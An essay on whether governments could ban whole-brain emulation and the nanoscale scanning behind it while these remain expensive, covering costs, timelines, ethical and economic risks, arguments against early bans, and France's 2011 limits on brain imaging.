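# Whether governments could ban brain emulation and brain scanning before they become cheap

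## What brain emulation requires and what it costs

Whole-brain emulation would copy a particular brain into software. Technicians would scan the preserved brain in enough detail to see how its cells connect, and a computer would run a model built from the scan. Nobody can do this for a human today, and an attempt would cost billions of dollars. The question is whether governments could ban emulation and the scanning it depends on while so few could try it, and whether the ban would hold once many could.

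*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025), the fullest survey of the field, takes its definitions from a 2008 roadmap by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom. A simulation produces the same outputs as a brain by any means, while an emulation does so by reproducing the causes at work inside the brain, down to a chosen level of physical detail. The report's example of a simulation is a language model trained on one person's diary. The model may match the writer's style and opinions, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it will probably invent an answer, because a diary contains far too little information to determine the state of the writer's brain. An emulation would contain the trace of the memory itself or report having none. To count as "whole brain", an emulation must include at least 90% of the brain's neurons.

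### Medical imaging and nanoscale scanning

Hospital scanners cannot supply the data for an emulation. Medical brain imaging mostly means magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) and electroencephalography (EEG, which picks up voltages through electrodes on the scalp), and both work on living people. An ordinary MRI scan resolves details about a millimetre across, and the best research machines resolve details around a tenth of that size. EEG is coarser and blurs signals from centimetres of cortex. Nanoscale brain scanning works on dead, preserved tissue, with pixels about 10 nanometres wide, or one hundred-thousandth of a millimetre.

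The largest piece of mouse brain densely reconstructed so far is one cubic millimetre of visual cortex. Zanichelli and colleagues counted about 120,000 neurons in it and 523 million synapses, the junctions across which neurons signal to each other. A clinical MRI scanner would show the whole cube as roughly one grey dot.

A ban on medical imaging, or on MRI outside medicine, would therefore not stop a laboratory from scanning a preserved brain with electron microscopes for emulation. Governments could also ban imaging whole human brains at the scale of synapses without affecting hospital scanners.

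In one case, researchers did use a medical scan to build a large brain model, and the result shows the limits of this approach. *Building Brains on a Computer* (2026), an essay by Schons, the project lead of the 2025 report, describes a simulation run in 2024 at Fudan University in China. It had 86 billion neurons, like a human brain, and ran on 14,000 graphics processors (GPUs, the chips that also train AI systems). The team had no connectome, which is a map of the neurons and the connections between them, so it extrapolated the wiring from an MRI scan of one team member's brain. The resulting connections were not those of any real person. The team also cut the synapses to about 600 per neuron, a fifth to a tenth of the real number. The program ran at 1/120th of natural speed, taking about ten hours to simulate five minutes of brain activity.

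### From a preserved brain to a running model

After death, technicians fix the brain with chemicals that preserve its fine structure and remove it from the skull. The older way to make its smallest parts visible is to cut the tissue into sections a few tens of nanometres thick and photograph each one with an electron microscope. Expansion microscopy, first reported in 2015, instead soaks the tissue in a polymer like the absorbent in diapers and swells it, now to as much as twenty times its original size. A light microscope cannot separate things closer together than about 200 nanometres, and many of the structures that matter are ten or twenty times smaller than that, but expansion makes them large enough to see with one.

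Both methods destroy the brain, so a team that later finds it failed to record an important molecule cannot go back and record it. No one knows how to collect the same detail from a living brain. Optical instruments that can distinguish single neurons there can image regions only a few millimetres wide.

The two methods also capture different information. Electron micrographs show the shape of a synapse but very little of its chemistry, such as which transmitter it uses and which receptors receive it, which helps determine how strongly one neuron drives the next. Fluorescent labels can mark particular proteins in expanded tissue, so the same images can show some of this chemistry. X-ray microscopy may one day image much thicker pieces with less cutting, though Zanichelli and colleagues class it as still emerging. With any of these instruments, images at 10 nanometres per pixel would take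 up about one exabyte (a billion gigabytes) for a mouse brain and 2 to 2.8 zettabytes (2,000 to 2,800 exabytes) for a human brain. The best recent compression shrinks such images by up to 128 times, which would still leave a human brain at roughly 16 to 22 exabytes.

Software then aligns the images and traces each neuron through them to produce the connectome. It sometimes breaks one neuron into pieces or fuses two into one, and people have to find and correct these mistakes by hand. By Schons's figures, this proofreading takes 20 to 30 minutes for a fruit-fly neuron and can take 40 hours or more for a mouse neuron, because it is larger and has many more branches. At 40 hours each, the 70 million neurons of a mouse would need 2.8 billion hours, well over a million working years. Mammalian connectomes therefore depend on automating proofreading. PATHFINDER, a tracing program that Google Research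 released in May 2025, scores whether a proposed join looks like a real neuron and cuts human proofreading by a factor of about 80. E11 Bio, a nonprofit research organisation, gives each neuron its own combination of protein labels, so that neighbouring cells show up in different colours and are harder to confuse.

Running a connectome requires a functional model, with equations for how each neuron responds to its inputs, how strong each synapse is, and how both change with experience. Even a fairly simple digital neuron has between 100 and 10,000 adjustable numbers. Researchers set these by recording from living brains, using implanted electrodes or fluorescent proteins that light up when a neuron is active, but no one has yet recorded 90% of the neurons of any animal at once. In people, researchers record only in clinical settings and from tiny volumes of the brain. Recording alone may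 not be enough, because many different settings of the model can produce the same activity, so Zanichelli and colleagues want experiments that switch chosen neurons on and off and measure the effects.

Researchers hope to learn from small animals how to infer a neuron's behaviour from its shape and chemistry, and then to apply that rule to dead tissue from large brains. Schons calls the approach speculative. If it worked, most of the rule would apply to later brains as well as the first, and whoever found it would probably publish it.

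The last step is to run the model on a computer and connect it to a simulated body or a robot so that it can sense and move.

For a ban, the important change in this sequence comes when the microscope images the brain. Until then, the work requires one physical brain, which it destroys. After that, the images, connectome, functional model and finally the emulation are all files that anyone who holds them can copy. The raw images would be awkward to smuggle because they take up so much storage, but the running model is much smaller. Schons puts the memory for a human-scale simulation at 1 to 3 petabytes (a petabyte is a million gigabytes), which would fit on 35 to 100 hard drives of 30 terabytes each.

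### The state of the work in five animals

The table follows Zanichelli and colleagues, whose survey closed in September 2025, with the fly maps of 2026 added.

| Animal | Neurons | Connectome | Most neurons recorded at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | about 300 | about ten, from different individuals | about half |
| Larval zebrafish | about 100,000 | several whole brains imaged, proofreading unfinished | about 80%, too slowly to catch single spikes |
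| Adult fruit fly | about 140,000 in the brain, 166,000 with the nerve cord | complete for both sexes | tens of thousands |
| Mouse | about 70 million | one cubic millimetre of cortex | about 1 million |
| Human | about 86 billion | one cubic millimetre of cortex, with 104 neurons fully proofread | tiny samples in patients |

Critics most often cite the worm, which nobody has emulated even though researchers published its first connectome in 1986. BAAIWorm, a 2024 model that couples a simulated nervous system to a simulated body, covers 136 of the worm's 300 neurons and reproduces little of its behaviour beyond the zigzag crawl. Schons replies that the obstacle is a lack of data. The best recordings capture half the neurons in an immobilised worm. They capture less than a third in a crawling one, which twists and swings its head too fast for any current algorithm to follow every cell.

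That reply is fair, but it does not cover everything in the 2025 report. In one experiment described there, Randi and colleagues activated a worm's neurons with light and measured how signals travelled between 23,433 pairs of them. The signals often did not follow the route predicted from the anatomy, because the neurons also release chemicals that act outside the synapses, which even a flawless wiring diagram would not show. As many as 40 to 50% of the synaptic connections can also differ between two worms of the same age and sex.

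Most of the news in 2026 concerned fruit flies. On June 8 *Nature* published a connectome covering both the brain and the nerve cord (the insect equivalent of a spinal cord) of an adult fly, according to SciTechDaily's *Scientists Mapped Every Neuron in a Fruit Fly*. On September 3 Januszewski and Jain (2026), in *5 amazing visuals show how the male fruit fly's brain map is advancing neuroscience*, announced a map of a male fly's central nervous system, which Google made with the Janelia Research Campus and other partners. The New Indian Express' *Scientists map 300 million connections in fruit fly brain* reports that the work took about four years and found more than 300 million synaptic connections. Zanichelli and colleagues had already listed the male map as fully proofread a year earlier, so the September announcement was more a release than an advance in what laboratories can do.

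The release set off a fashion for videos in which a "fly brain" plays computer games or steers a robot. In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, Mineault (2026) examined the demonstrations whose source code he could find. Most do not complete the loop from sensation to movement. The Beat Saber video's creator conceded that his fly had overlearned a single track and made little use of what it saw. Mineault concludes that "we have not uploaded flies".

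A more serious claim came from Eon Systems, a startup that says it has connected an emulation of a fly's brain, with over 125,000 neurons and 50 million synapses, to a virtual body and obtained several behaviours. According to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*, the brain model rests on one that Philip Shiu and colleagues published in 2024, and Eon had not released the new part, the link between brain and body. The 2024 model is good but narrow. Shiu's team fed simulated sugar signals into its taste neurons and let activity spread through the connectome. The resulting firing matched recordings from real flies reasonably well for feeding and grooming, but most of the virtual brain was inactive during the test, and the model does not fly, learn or court. Eon's use of "emulation" is therefore premature by the definition at the start of this section. The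 company nonetheless plans to emulate a mouse within two years.

Zebrafish may matter more than flies for progress toward human brain emulation, because they are vertebrates and their larvae are transparent. A collaboration of Harvard, Janelia and Google recorded over 70,000 neurons in one larva during nine behavioural tasks, then scanned the same animal's brain with an electron microscope. Such paired data are the most needed for the functional model. Schons expected the fish's connectome in 2026. *O cérebro de uma mosca foi mapeado por completo*, an article in Portuguese written after the September fly map, still describes a whole-brain larval connectome as under construction.

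Nobody has scanned a whole mouse brain at synaptic resolution. The US National Institutes of Health aims to scan about one thirtieth of one by 2028 and to have the infrastructure for a complete mouse connectome by 2033. The human sample is one cubic millimetre of temporal cortex, less than a millionth of a human brain.

### Scanning costs

The usual measure is the cost of reconstructing one neuron, from sample preparation through proofreading. *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (2025), a short summary of a longer report and its companion materials, gives a cost of about $16,000 for the worm in 1986 and a projected cost of about $1 by 2030. Recent projects in small animals cost about $100 per neuron, so the cost fell by a factor of about 160 in almost forty years and would have to fall by another factor of 100 in roughly five. Automated proofreading could conceivably achieve that. These figures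 also make the trend look too favorable for mammals, because a fly's neuron is much smaller than a mouse's. Schons gives about $1,000 per neuron for proofreading alone in rodents.

The Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, estimated in 2023 that imaging a mouse brain would take 20 electron microscopes running in parallel for about five years and cost $200 million to $300 million, Schons reports. Human proofreading would add $7 billion to $21 billion, and the whole project might take 17 years. Schons now thinks expansion microscopy, protein barcodes and PATHFINDER could produce the same map in about five years for $100 million. Elsewhere in the essay he writes "low hundreds of millions" for the first mouse, and the higher figure seems safer because no one has yet run the three techniques together on a whole brain.

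Two rough estimates put the cost of scanning a human brain at about $100 billion, though neither is a costed plan. Schons multiplies his mouse figure by a thousand, assuming that software has taken over the proofreading. He expects later scans to cost tens of billions because the microscopes would already be paid for. The summary's projected cost of one dollar per neuron gives $86 billion for 86 billion neurons.

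Electron microscopy alone could cost more than $100 billion. Wellcome's mouse brain scan needs 100 machine-years, and a human brain produces 2,000 to 2,800 times as much image data, so a human scan needs at least 200,000 machine-years. Suitable microscopes cost $500,000 to $10 million each and last a few years, so buying enough of them would cost from tens of billions to several hundred billion dollars, a range that includes $100 billion. Scaling up Wellcome's imaging budget gives $400 billion to $840 billion.

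Expansion microscopy might be far cheaper. Fast light-sheet microscopes, which illuminate a thin plane of tissue at a time, cost roughly $175,000 to $250,000 each. If their images were good enough for a connectome, some 16,000 of them, costing about $4 billion, could scan a human brain in a year. This rough estimate leaves out much of the labour and storage, as well as any repeat rounds of staining. It also assumes that the microscopes can combine high speed with high resolution, which is unproven. The 2025 report provides evidence for each separately. Researchers have expanded mouse cortex enough to resolve about 20 nanometres and trace its neurons densely, and in other work they have imaged entire mouse brains very quickly at a lower resolution. With the slower microscopes used so far for the high-resolution work, scanning a human brain would take on the order of 900,000 microscope-years.

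So the price of the scan, the largest physical obstacle to emulation, is uncertain by a factor of 25 or more. Only a few governments and the largest companies could consider it at $100 billion, but considerably more could at $4 billion. Electron microscopes suited to this work are specialised machines, whereas expansion microscopy needs chemicals, robots and many fairly simple light microscopes, which biologists buy for many other purposes.

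### The cost of running an emulation

Running the finished model costs less than making it. Schons estimates that a mouse-scale simulation with the simplest possible neurons would need about 20 GPUs today and a human-scale one about 20,000. Memory is the constraint, because the chips spend most of their time moving data rather than calculating. He estimates that the human-scale model would need 1 to 3 petabytes of memory. Nvidia's H100, a standard AI chip of the early 2020s, holds 80 gigabytes, so the model would fill about 12,500 to 37,500 of them. Nvidia's later Blackwell Ultra holds 288 gigabytes, which lowers the count to about 3,500 to 10,400.

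At an assumed rent of $2 per chip per hour, 20,000 H100s cost $40,000 an hour. AI companies routinely spend that much, but a private person could not afford it. Modeling neurons in more detail would raise the cost. So would adding plasticity, the lasting change in connections by which a brain learns, which most present models leave out. But the price of computing keeps falling for reasons unrelated to brains, so a government that allowed the scan could not rely on the cost of hardware to stop people from running copies of the resulting emulation.

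### The people and their timelines

Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation, and fewer than 5,000 if neighbouring work in neuroscience, hardware and software is included. *State of Brain Emulation 2025* says that everyone focused specifically on emulation would fit into a single workshop room. It puts global funding for basic neuroscience at roughly $0.5 billion a year over the past two decades, split among many small academic grants. The summary concludes that a single newcomer or funder could make an outsized difference, and Zanichelli and colleagues hope their survey will draw new talent into the field. With so few people in the field, a government that wanted to stop the work would have few people to stop. But emulation also relies on researchers who build better microscopes and tracing software for ordinary neuroscience,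 and most of them have no interest in emulating anyone.

Schons expects an accurate emulation of an animal with under a million neurons, such as a fruit fly or a larval zebrafish, within three to eight years, given an investment of around $100 million. If that succeeds, he expects a convincing mouse emulation in the 2030s for about $1 billion and a first human one in the late 2040s for tens of billions. The human figure is lower than his estimate of what a human connectome would cost at today's prices, so the forecast assumes that prices will fall further. He says costs could easily be ten times higher, and the dates could slip by ten years for the mouse and by 20 to 50 for the human, which could delay human emulation until the end of the century.

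He also doubts that progress in AI will bring these dates forward as much as readers might suppose. AI has sped up neuron tracing, which is a software problem. But chemistry limits how fast tissue can be fixed, stained and expanded, and these slow steps hold up a pipeline with dozens of steps in sequence. The argument is persuasive for scanning a single brain but weaker for inventing better methods, where AI could help choose the experiments. His wide margins ought therefore to extend toward earlier dates as well as later ones.

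All these dates are for a generic human brain. Schons expects the first emulations to resemble no one in particular, because the data will almost certainly come from many people. He gives no date for the further step of copying a specific person, with their memories and character.

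## The argument for banning emulation while it is still expensive

People who favour an early ban think governments would be too late if they waited until someone was close to making a human emulation, even though that is probably decades away. While a scan costs billions of dollars, a government has only a handful of possible builders to stop, and that number grows as the price falls. This argument is only about when to ban emulation, so it matters only to people who already have some reason to want a ban.

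### Reasons for wanting a ban

An emulation of a human brain might feel pain as the original did. Metzinger (2021), in *Artificial suffering*, called for a worldwide moratorium on research that could make machines conscious, because he fears that suffering will increase enormously if conscious machines multiply. *The problem of artificial suffering*, a critical summary of his paper, points out that the argument also has deep implications for emulation. The question will arise for emulated animals before it does for emulated people. Sandberg (2014), in *Ethics of brain emulations*, called the moral status of an emulated animal uncertain and proposed a principle of analogy for judging how researchers treat it.

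Emulations are also easy to exploit, because whoever steals the file can run it as often as they like. Hanson (1994), an economist who welcomes the technology on the whole, warned in *If Uploads Come First* that a single theft could lead to "millions of illicit copies tortured into working as slaves", and that such torture would leave no physical trace. In *The Age of Em*, a book about a world run by emulations, Hanson (2016) accepts that slavery would be possible but expects emulations to earn so little that owning one would bring hardly any profit. That would weaken the commercial motive, but it would not protect an emulation from a sadist or a careless experimenter.

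Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, raise another difficulty for anyone who hopes to make such minds and treat them well. Developers should avoid both losing control of advanced AI and mistreating it, but they argue that this would be extremely hard if the systems merit moral consideration. The obvious way to avoid this problem is not to create such systems, though they describe that option as possibly unrealistic and "perhaps fleeting".

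Another worry is that emulations would displace people. Scientific American's *Should We Let Uploaded Brains Take Over the World?* gives two reasons why they might become very powerful, which are that they could think faster than people by running on faster hardware and that they could be copied repeatedly. Hanson illustrates the effect on wages with an emulated contract lawyer who agrees to another copy whenever that copy could earn enough to find life worth living. She and a few like her keep copying until pay drops to the lowest amount any of them will accept, and by then a large share of all contract lawyers are copies of one person. In the later book he estimates that scans of about 1,000 people, with 1,000 useful adjustments to their minds, would bring almost all wages to within a factor of four of the cost of the hardware. A human-scale model currently costs about $40,000 an hour,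 too much to compete with human lawyers, so this danger would arrive with cheap computing rather than with the first scan. Hanson expects people who own shares in the new economy to grow rich, while those who have only their labour to sell would lose their income.

*Whole brain emulation*, an overview by the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, also describes a political danger. Digital people would not age or die, so whoever held power among them could keep it and enforce their values for a very long time. The worst case would be a totalitarian state that never ends.

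*A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, an essay on the online forum LessWrong, objects to the research more than to its goal. Its author would welcome a finished human emulation as a very capable mind with human values, but expects researchers to master the brain piecemeal, because some of its many cell types and mechanisms are much easier to copy than others. Long before they can emulate a whole brain, they will have accurate models of some of the parts that make people intelligent. AI companies are better placed than anyone to use those models, and could build a powerful system that lacked human motives. The author thinks that solving anywhere between 5% and 95% of the problem would do harm, and expects most projects to stall in that range.

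So far there is little evidence for this. The essay concedes that AI has taken few ideas from neuroscience, which it says has not yet advanced far enough to offer many. It does cite Flourish, a company with $500 million in funding, where a neuroscientist speaks of collecting brain data at several scales to find the brain's "core algorithm".

One commenter on the essay agrees about projects that aim at a human emulation but defends connectomics. The commenter argues that the cortex runs one fairly uniform learning algorithm, which small laboratories already study piece by piece, so AI companies would learn little more about it from a map of a whole brain. The same map would help researchers understand the few thousand small groups of neurons behind innate drives such as compassion, which the commenter considers important for making AI safe. Neuroscientists now characterise about ten of these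 groups a year, and at that rate the full set would take centuries. If the commenter is right, a ban on all nanoscale scanning would stop useful research as well as dangerous research.

### The window argument

None of these reasons settles when a government should act. The case for acting early has four premises and a conclusion:

1. High cost limits who can build an emulation.
2. Governments can watch a small number of builders.
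3. The cost will fall, and the number of possible builders will grow.
4. Once emulation pays, an industry will form around it and lobby against a ban.
5. Governments should therefore ban emulation while it is still expensive.

The window is the period in which so few actors can afford emulation that a government could enforce a ban on it.

Cost keeps most people out, but it doesn't ensure that those who remain are cautious. Only large states and the biggest companies could spend $100 billion on a scan, and a large state can exempt itself from its own law. The cost of scanning also limits only who can make the first emulation. Someone who steals the finished file needs no microscopes and pays only for chips, so a single leak could end the opportunity for a ban even if scanning remained expensive.

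A government could detect some kinds of work on emulation more easily than others. A human scan by electron microscopy would take at least 200,000 machine-years, and buying enough machines to do it would be hard to hide. Expansion microscopy might need only about 16,000 light microscopes of a kind biologists buy for other work, and a determined state could hide them by spreading them across many laboratories. Copying would be even harder to detect. Hanson says that strong global coordination could limit it, but only with strong surveillance, "which is hard to manage".

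Research may be the hardest stage to control. The commenter on the LessWrong essay doubts that anyone could shut down AI-related basic research in every country, and notes that checking basic research is nobody's job, even when it might lead to new weapons. The essay's author replied that treaties, professional norms and stigma could make scientists afraid to share dangerous findings. That would not stop the work forever, but it could delay it considerably. They were arguing about advanced AI, which needs no equivalent of a whole-brain scan. For emulation, a government would have a better chance of enforcing a ban on scanning than on the underlying science, because it could look for the machines and tissue.

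The fourth premise, about an industry and its lobby, is half right. Hanson expects investors to pay for emulations as soon as emulations can earn wages, and he expects the change to be abrupt. A lobby that formed that quickly would leave legislators little time to respond, which favours acting before it exists. But opposition to emulations would also grow. Hanson predicts that voters who already resent competition from foreign workers would react strongly against "machine-people" who undercut them. Support for a ban might then peak just as enforcement became hardest. In the early years, indifference is a more likely obstacle than lobbying. The LessWrong commenter observes that people have warned about AI since Alan Turing's day, and that almost nobody cared until the danger seemed close.

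Even if all four premises are true, the conclusion also requires that a ban passed during the window would remain effective after the window closes. Suppose a law passes in 2030 and a scan costs $10 million by 2050. Inspectors in 2050 would face as many potential builders as they would have without the law. They would have some advantages, since no company would have built a business on emulation and the treaties and inspection teams would already exist. The window argument does not show whether those advantages would be enough to sustain the ban.

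### How long the window might last

The premise that costs will fall is the only one that can be quantified. The cost per neuron is projected to fall from about $16,000 in 1986 to $1 in 2030, which means it halves roughly every 3.1 years. If something costs *C* now and its price halves every *T* years, it reaches a lower price *P* after *T* × log₂(*C*/*P*) years. An $86 billion human connectome would take 6.4 halvings to fall to $1 billion, which many governments and large companies could pay, and 13.1 halvings to fall to $10 million, the budget of a modest start-up.

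| Starting cost of a human connectome | Cost halves every | Reaches $1 billion | Reaches $10 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| $86 billion in 2030 | 3.1 years | about 2050 | about 2071 |
| $86 billion in 2030 | 1 year | 2036 | 2043 |
| $4 billion in 2026 | 3.1 years | 2032 | 2053 |
| $4 billion in 2026 | 1 year | 2028 | about 2035 |
| $8.6 trillion in 2025 | 5.3 years | about 2095 | about 2130 |

The last row uses only costs that laboratories have already achieved. The cost per neuron has fallen 160-fold since 1986, to about $100, which means it has halved every 5.3 years. At that price, a human connectome would cost $8.6 trillion. The 3.1-year halving time is shorter largely because it includes a forecast that the cost will reach one dollar per neuron by 2030, which would require it to halve about every nine months from 2025 on. Even the last row understates the cost for humans, because its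 prices come from small animals.

The rows that start at $4 billion have the opposite weakness because they depend on the unproven light-sheet estimate, so they are better read as the earliest that falling costs alone could plausibly close the window. On these assumptions, a start-up could afford to map a human connectome in about ten years or in about a hundred, which is too uncertain for a government to plan a ban around.

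The exercise also covers only the cost of the connectome. An emulation needs a functional model too, and no one yet knows what that would cost or whether the current approach to developing one will work. Without one, emulation could remain impossible long after scans became cheap. But once someone had published a functional model, later builders could use it for almost nothing, so the cost of emulation would drop suddenly even if the cost of scanning had fallen gradually.

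Emulation requires fast computers, scans and models of cells, and Hanson considers what would happen if each arrived last. If computers come last, people see the change coming and many take part in it. If scans come last, people also have warning, but few people or places are involved at first. If cell models come last, the change is unexpected and again involves few people or places at first. The third case is a serious possibility, because computers are the closest to ready and cell models are the least understood. It is also the worst case for a ban based on the price of scanning, because cheap scanners might be in ordinary use by the time anyone saw a reason to restrict them.

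The table leaves out failed attempts, the computers needed to run the emulation, and the effect of a ban on prices. If a ban kept investors away from whole-brain scanning, prices would fall more slowly, though ordinary neuroscience would keep improving the microscopes and the tracing software. With fewer than 500 people working directly on emulation, a start-up with $10 million in 2050 might still find no skilled people to hire.

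### How AI could shorten the window

AI has already removed much of the cost of proofreading. If the 80-fold saving from Google's tracing program PATHFINDER held across a whole mouse brain, proofreading would cost roughly $90 million to $260 million, instead of the $7 billion to $21 billion that Wellcome allowed for it. The entire project, including imaging, would cost about $290 million to $560 million, or roughly 25 to 38 times less than without the saving. At the trend rate of halving every 3.1 years, costs would take about 15 years to fall that far.

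Better tracing software could not cut costs as much again. Even if proofreading were free, imaging a mouse brain by Wellcome's method would still cost $200 million to $300 million, so better software could save at most about half of the total. Cutting costs much further would require better microscopes and chemistry, and the experiments needed to improve those take time however clever the person or program designing them.

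AI could help there as well, by choosing which stains or polymers to try, designing instruments and running laboratory robots around the clock. It could help most with the functional model, which requires finding the rule that links a neuron's shape and chemistry to its behaviour. Machine learning is well suited to inferring such rules from large sets of paired data, such as the zebrafish recordings. A program that found the rule would remove the one obstacle that would remain once scanning was cheap. Nobody has done this for a whole animal, and the best fly model reproduces only a few behaviours, so the evidence that AI speeds up tracing is much stronger than the evidence that it will solve the remaining problems.

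AI might also reduce demand for emulations. Hanson's forecasts depend on emulations being the first machines able to do most human work. *The Age of Em* assumes that other AI will be less than halfway to human ability when ems arrive, which recent progress has made doubtful. If ordinary AI can do the contract lawyer's job first, an investor has much less reason to pay for her emulation. The remaining demand would come from scientists, people who hope to survive death, and people who think emulations are safer than other AI. They would form a smaller lobby than the one predicted in the window argument.

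### The case against acting early

The most direct objection is that delay makes emulation more dangerous. *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?* (Eckersley and Sandberg, 2014) concludes that emulation would be safer if it came sooner, because slower processors would make its effects more gradual. With less confidence, the paper adds that it may be safer to scan brains before neuroscientists fully understand them, since more emulations would then exist at the start.

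If the price of computing halved every two and a half years, an assumption made here only for illustration, the $40,000 an hour for a human-scale model would fall to about $156 after 20 years and 61 cents after 40. At today's prices, a builder could afford to run very few emulations in the first year of emulation. If a ban lasted 40 years and then failed, the builder could run about 65,000 times as many for the same money.

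Hanson had made a similar argument twenty years earlier. Without a world government or strong agreements among states, he wrote, some country would develop uploads (his term then for emulations) anyway, so a ban would only postpone them. Computers would keep improving in the meantime, and the first few people uploaded could then make copies so cheaply that "billions of copies of the first few dozen uploads" might fill nearly every job. Delay would therefore make the change more sudden and more unequal. Even a world government might miss uploading hidden by cryptography. If voters insisted on action, Hanson would have politicians tax uploads and their copies and pay the proceeds to those who lost out, though he warned against especially heavy taxes and against treating uploads as property.

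*The Age of Em* says less about law. Hanson assumes competitive markets with little regulation, and only briefly discusses laws against copying and stronger global governance, as variations on that scenario. He expects the first cities that support ems to gain an advantage. In a Reddit Q&A reproduced in Afflictor's *A Few Places Will Let Ems Go Wild*, he predicted that most places would go slowly, with commissions, reports and small trials, while a few would let ems do as they liked, "perhaps just due to neglect". He thought those few would come to dominate the world economy, and that ems might retaliate against the places that had held them back.

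If an economy of brain emulations (ems) could double every few weeks, as Hanson forecasts, one city that allowed ems would be enough to defeat a ban, and every government would know it. But the forecast depends on the assumption that ems arrive before other AI that is equally capable. If capable AI were already widespread, a city would gain much less by allowing ems.

Hanson, like Eckersley and Sandberg, has in mind a ban that eventually fails. Their argument is strong against a weak ban but doesn't apply to one that lasts. Even against a weak ban, it is becoming somewhat less persuasive, because the slow, expensive computers that were expected to make emulation arrive gradually are disappearing with or without a ban, as the AI industry has already built large stocks of fast chips.

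Eckersley and Sandberg also argue that the danger depends on computer security. They consider emulation comparatively safe if owners can keep thieves from using their processors, but think it could upset the balance between states if processing time is easy to steal. If emulations' computers can be kept secure, they tentatively favour open research and free software. Free software would make a later ban harder to enforce, since anyone could already have the code, so a government that wanted to keep the option of a ban would have to decide against openness early.

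Some writers on AI safety also object to a ban because they would rather have emulations than other kinds of advanced AI. 80,000 Hours, drawing on Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), lists three advantages: people have long experience of understanding human minds, an emulation would probably start with human motives, and emulations of worms and other simple animals would give warning before a human one arrived. But human motives include selfishness and cruelty, and an emulation might not keep the motives it started with. The brain data could also help companies build less safe AI modelled loosely on the brain. And emulations might not prevent the later arrival of something more capable, so the world might have to get through two dangerous transitions. The organisation recommends studying how to govern emulation but does not commit to speeding it up.

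The preference makes practical sense only if emulations can arrive before advanced AI. *Digital people could make AI safer*, a forum post sympathetic to the idea, admits that there is only a small chance of this, because emulations seem a long way off while advanced AI could be near. Schons's dates put the first human emulation in the late 2040s at the earliest, so a ban passed now would probably prevent few emulations that could have helped with AI safety. It could do more harm to neuroscience if it covered connectomics.

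### Writing the law too early

A legislature that bans emulation while it is still expensive must also define something that does not yet exist. This is an instance of the Collingridge dilemma, which David Collingridge described in 1980. While a technology is young, governments can still change its course but do not know what it will do. By the time they know, it is too entrenched to change easily.

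An early ban on brain scanning could miss methods developed later. A legislator who read the 2008 roadmap for emulation and wanted to ban the necessary scans might well have banned slicing brains for electron microscopes. That law would not have covered expansion microscopy, which arrived seven years later. If a ban copied the 90% threshold for a "whole" brain, a laboratory could avoid it by stopping at 89% of the neurons. A ban on copying a particular person would not cover the composite human emulations that Schons expects to come first.

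Legislators could avoid the worst of this by defining the ban by result rather than by instrument. They might, for instance, forbid anyone to image more than a set volume of human brain tissue finely enough to trace its synapses, and require a review of these limits every few years. Such a rule would allow neuroscientists to keep imaging the cubic-millimetre samples they use now. It would not cover functional models that laboratories build from animals or from many small human samples, so part of the danger would remain.

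Metzinger combines a very broad ban with an end date to deal with ignorance about the future. Until 2050, his moratorium would forbid "all research that directly aims at or knowingly risks the emergence of artificial consciousness" on hardware that is not alive. In the meantime, researchers would gather evidence so that increasingly precise constraints could replace the blanket rule. Emulation is not his main subject, but the wording would cover a project to run a human brain on a computer if such a computer could be conscious at all. It would not cover brain implants, since they go into living people, but there is a separate proposal for a moratorium on their non-medical uses.

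Such a broad rule would be hard to enforce, because there is no agreed test for consciousness in a machine and an inspector could not tell which projects broke the rule. Because the rule covers only those who act "knowingly", laboratories would have a reason not to find out whether their systems were conscious. A team that suspected its system could suffer would have a reason to hide this, and so could not seek help in treating the system better. A rule about scanning a given volume of tissue at a given resolution would be much easier to check.

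*Questioning the Moratorium on Synthetic Phenomenology* (2024) goes further and calls Metzinger's proposal unsound as formulated, arguing that it rests on a category error common in discussions of AI. That objection is weaker when applied to emulations than to AI in general, because emulations would reproduce the workings of a brain that could certainly suffer. Someone who believes that only living tissue can feel would still reject the moratorium in both cases.

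The moratorium's end date is poorly suited to emulation. On Schons's forecast, the moratorium would mostly restrict work on mice, and on fish and flies if they count as conscious, then expire around the time of the first attempts to emulate a human. On the 3.1-year projection, the cost of a human connectome would fall to $1 billion in about the year the moratorium expires. Governments that wanted to prevent human emulation would have to renew it just as many more builders could afford to try.

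## France's limits on brain imaging since 2011

France's bioethics laws, first passed in 1994, provide for their own revision, so legislators regularly reconsider the country's limits on biomedical technology. Parliament revised the laws in 2004, 2011 and 2021, and since 2011 they have restricted the purposes for which anyone may scan a brain. Legislators had hospital scanners in mind rather than the nanoscale scanning that emulation needs, but the law is a rare example of a limit on brain scanning that applies to the purpose of a scan, whatever machine is used. CNRS News' *Neuroscience in the Courtroom* (2018), an article on the work of the legal scholar Sonia Desmoulin-Canselier, describes the law as a worldwide precedent.

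### The closed list

Article 16-14 of the Civil Code allows brain imaging only for medicine, scientific research and expert examinations in court cases. French Business Law's *Article 16-14 of the French Civil Code* gives the current text, which since 2021 has barred the use of functional imaging (imaging of brain activity) in court examinations. The person must consent in writing before the scan, after being told what the examination involves and what it is for. The consent must state that purpose, and the person can withdraw it at any time without formality.

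*La loi de bioéthique protège-t-elle contre le neurodéterminisme ?* (Desmoulin-Canselier, 2020) explains that the article excludes marketing, insurance and hiring by leaving them off its list of permitted uses. This helps legislators who cannot foresee how people will use a technology, since any unlisted use is illegal by default. Desmoulin-Canselier credits the list with outlawing some practices before they could develop outside hospitals, laboratories and courts. To that extent the list was a pre-emptive ban, though on new uses of existing machines rather than on a new technology.

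### How Parliament wrote and revised it

A special committee of the National Assembly added the article in 2011 because Jean Leonetti, a member of the Assembly, wanted it. It was modeled on the law on genetic tests, because brain images, like genes, can reveal intimate facts, and people may be tempted to read too much into them.

Advisers objected mainly to letting courts use brain imaging. Parliament's science office, OPECST, had recommended in 2008 that courts not use it at all. The committee's rapporteur replied that experts would use scans only to establish an injury or a mental disorder, and that the scans could not be used as lie detectors. But the article as passed contained no such restriction.

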